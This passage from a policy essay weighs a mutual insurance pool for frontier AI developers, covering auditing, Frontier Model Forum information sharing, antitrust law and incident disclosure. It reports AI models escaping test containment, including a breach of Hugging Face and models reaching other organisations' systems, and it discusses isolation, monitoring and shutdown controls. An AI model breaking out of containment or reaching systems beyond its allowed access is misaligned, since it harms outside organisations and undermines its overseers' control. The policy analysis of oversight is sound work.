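A mutual could reduce the problem by choosing and paying the auditors itself. A developer that hires its own auditor makes the choice alone, but in a mutual of five equal members it would have one vote in five. Members would still share an interest in avoiding expensive requirements. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body to oversee auditors. Its standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That would protect the public better than having five developers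 oversee the auditors who check them.

### What developers already share

Six companies have been sharing some safety information since March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a voluntary agreement that covers three kinds of information:

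- flaws in models, such as ways to get around their safeguards;
- threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models;
- model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. The list doesn't include setting insurance premiums or deciding whether to cover a company, so a mutual would need a new agreement before it could use this information against a risky member.

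The agreement shows that competitors can exchange sensitive warnings, but it falls well short of peer inspection. Members decide what to share, and nothing in the Forum's description gives them a right to enter each other's offices or demand records. The Forum says sharing has led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples. Trout says it could be the beginning of an AI version of INPO, but with a very long way to go.

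The Forum acknowledges that companies hold back information because they fear it could bring a regulatory penalty, help a competitor or expose them to a lawsuit. In a pool, they would also fear that it could raise their premiums.

Developers sometimes cooperate more publicly, as in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of December 5, 2026. The companies issued it after telling the government about weaknesses they had found. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, but the statement announced no pause.

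Two fierce rivals can evidently agree on how to handle dangerous knowledge without sharing an insurance bill, at least when the government is paying close attention. A pool would also have to check that each company had actually restricted access, including when doing so lost it customers.

### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Safety cooperation is often lawful, but a pool would bring together most of the leading companies in a concentrated market and give them reasons to discuss each other's plans. A company harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses.

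The first difficulty is that sharing information can break antitrust law. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes that had exchanged prices, because the exchange tended to stabilise prices in a market with few dominant sellers. In a 1978 case about plasterboard, it made clear that exchanging such information isn't automatically illegal. Courts consider the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged.

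In 2014 the two US federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A warning about a flaw in a common safeguard would therefore be much easier to defend under antitrust law than a list of launch dates and prices. An AI pool could keep the two kinds of information separate by giving commercial details only to independent staff. The Frontier Model Forum built legal and technical safeguards partly to comply with antitrust law.

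Refusing cover to a competitor is more dangerous. If federal law required the cover and only the mutual sold it, five developers could shut down a sixth by rejecting its application. They might have a sound safety reason, or they might have written the standards around their own methods so that a newcomer with a different design could not pass.

In 1985, the Supreme Court ruled on a similar problem, in which a buying cooperative for office-supply shops had expelled a member. It held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, but suggested that it could be if the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A sole supplier of compulsory insurance would closely fit that description. The pool could reduce the risk with published entry rules, decisions by independent staff and an appeal to a regulator. Trout's compulsory pool of ordinary insurers could also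 cover companies that the mutual turned away.

An agreement to slow down would be even harder to defend under antitrust law. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree to limits on developing increasingly powerful models, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (do Rosario, 2026). Such limits might be wise, but antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court rejected the argument, holding that the society could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was unreasonable.

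Insurance has its own antitrust exemption, but it wouldn't cover most peer monitoring. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 shields the "business of insurance" from federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it, except for boycotts, coercion and intimidation. To decide what counts as the business of insurance, courts ask whether a practice spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether it involves only companies in the insurance industry.

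The Supreme Court applied these tests to peer review in 1982. An insurer had asked a committee of chiropractors to judge whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable, and the Court held that the exemption did not cover this arrangement. It probably would not cover engineers from one AI developer reviewing another's model either. The exemption is more likely to protect the pool when the pool combines loss data to calculate premiums. An offshore mutual might lack even that protection if no state regulated it.

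Trout expects a well-designed insurance mandate to shield developers from antitrust claims over safety practices. A duty to buy insurance wouldn't do this unless Congress wrote the protection into the law. The law could allow members to share test results and agree on safety requirements, while leaving price-fixing and the unfair exclusion of rivals illegal. Without such a law, developers could ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, but a favourable answer would not stop a rejected competitor from suing.

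### The Hugging Face breach as a test

OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, and the breach is a useful test of whether a pool would have inspected the right things. The next month, the legal research institute LawAI held an event about this and the summer's other failures to contain AI agents (LawAI, 2026).

A pool that reviewed models only before their release could easily have missed the breach, because OpenAI's models got out while the company was still testing them. Its inspectors would have needed to examine the test itself, and could have asked how well OpenAI had isolated the models from the internet, what the models could reach if the isolation failed, who was watching them, and how quickly someone could stop them.

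The pool could then have required outside specialists to try to break the isolation before any test of dangerous hacking skills. It could also have required live monitoring, a reliable way to shut the test down, and immediate notice to the pool and to any outside company affected. These are fairly ordinary precautions, and an experienced inspector might have thought of most of them in advance. The inspector would have been much less certain to find the particular weakness. Reactor inspectors knew that boric acid corroded steel and still missed the hole at Davis-Besse.

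A pool would have had a clearer advantage after the breach. It could have told the other members what went wrong and required each of them to check its own tests within days. Models from three developers misbehaved in similar ways, so the warning would have been relevant. But companies often disclose incidents some time after they happen, and a warning in July would have come too late to prevent any incidents that had already occurred.

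Claims alone might not have prompted an investigation of the summer's breakouts. CSIS found that none of them did substantial harm, so a pool that covered only catastrophes might have received no claims. Members would therefore have to report near misses even when they weren't seeking a payout.

A higher premium wouldn't have worried OpenAI much either. Doubling the $20 million premium would have cost the company about as much extra as it expected to burn every four hours in 2026. The threat of losing cover would matter far more, provided the law required OpenAI to have it.

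Penalties could also discourage safety testing. OpenAI was testing for dangerous abilities, and so was Anthropic when its models gained access to other organisations' systems. If the pool raised premiums after every accident in a safety test, developers might run fewer tests and learn less about their models. It would be better to penalise poor isolation or late reporting, and to penalise skipping the test more heavily.

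### How monitoring could make AI less safe

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to hide each other's mistakes as well as prevent them. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that they settled abruptly under pressure from other reactor owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. Trout uses the story to show an industry learning that its members depend on each other, but it also shows reactor owners suppressing information that the public and other engineers could have used.

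AI developers have disclosed a lot without belonging to a pool. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a series of alarming announcements by the companies themselves. A developer might have said less if it feared that disclosure would lead to a higher premium, questions from a rival and a lawsuit from a victim. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold already considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting, the power to investigate serious cases, and better visibility into how companies use models internally.

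The Frontier Model Forum worries that companies will share less if sharing a warning automatically triggers a duty to report it to the government. As an industry body, it has an interest in limiting that duty, but the concern is reasonable. The law could require developers to report serious harm to outsiders and let them share near misses in confidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and audits, provided that protection doesn't leave victims with nobody to sue. The pool could help by penalizing developers much more for hiding an incident than for having one.

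An insurer may also be afraid to give safety advice. Trout cites research by the law professor Kyle Logue showing that courts can hold insurers liable when they undertake serious safety work for a customer. A mutual that approved a model shortly before a catastrophe could expect to be sued. The mutual could disclaim responsibility, as NEIL does, or the law could channel all liability to the developer. Either would make inspectors more willing to help, but would also give the mutual less reason to avoid bad advice.

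A subtler danger is that negligence law can give an insurer of the whole industry a reason to keep safety standards low. Trout thinks such an insurer would still bring the worst members up to the usual standard. It might also raise that standard if the risk was very high, if better safety made its losses less volatile, or if a legal mandate guaranteed that members would keep buying cover. A small AI pool might well meet the first two conditions. Strict liability would be a more dependable remedy.

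Even high standards could be risky if they were uniform. If the pool required all five developers to use the same safeguard and it had an undiscovered flaw, one attacker could defeat it at all five. The pool would have made losses less frequent but more correlated. It could partly avoid this by requiring results, such as resistance to a certain kind of attack, and letting each developer choose its own method.

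A mutual would also have the money and motive to lobby for narrower liability. Trout thinks insurers' influence is easy to exaggerate. Lawyers for injured people oppose insurers' lawyers within the legal profession, courts in many places award more when a defendant is insured, and a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of the insurance lobby's influence. This is reassuring about ordinary insurers, but a developers' mutual would lobby alongside its owners, which include some of the richest companies in the world.

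Finally, private inspections could give governments an excuse not to build their own expertise. Trout takes this concern seriously but replies that private and public regulation can support each other. Insurers have sometimes developed safety measures and then lobbied the government to require them, as they did with airbags. The threat of public regulation also helps keep private regulators strict, and a pool could give the government data about incidents.

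The reply depends on the government remaining a credible threat. Even the NRC now plans to inspect reactors less, but it has decades of experience and the power to close a plant. A government that relied on an AI pool from the start would have neither, and after a disaster it might have to ask the developers' own inspectors what had gone wrong.
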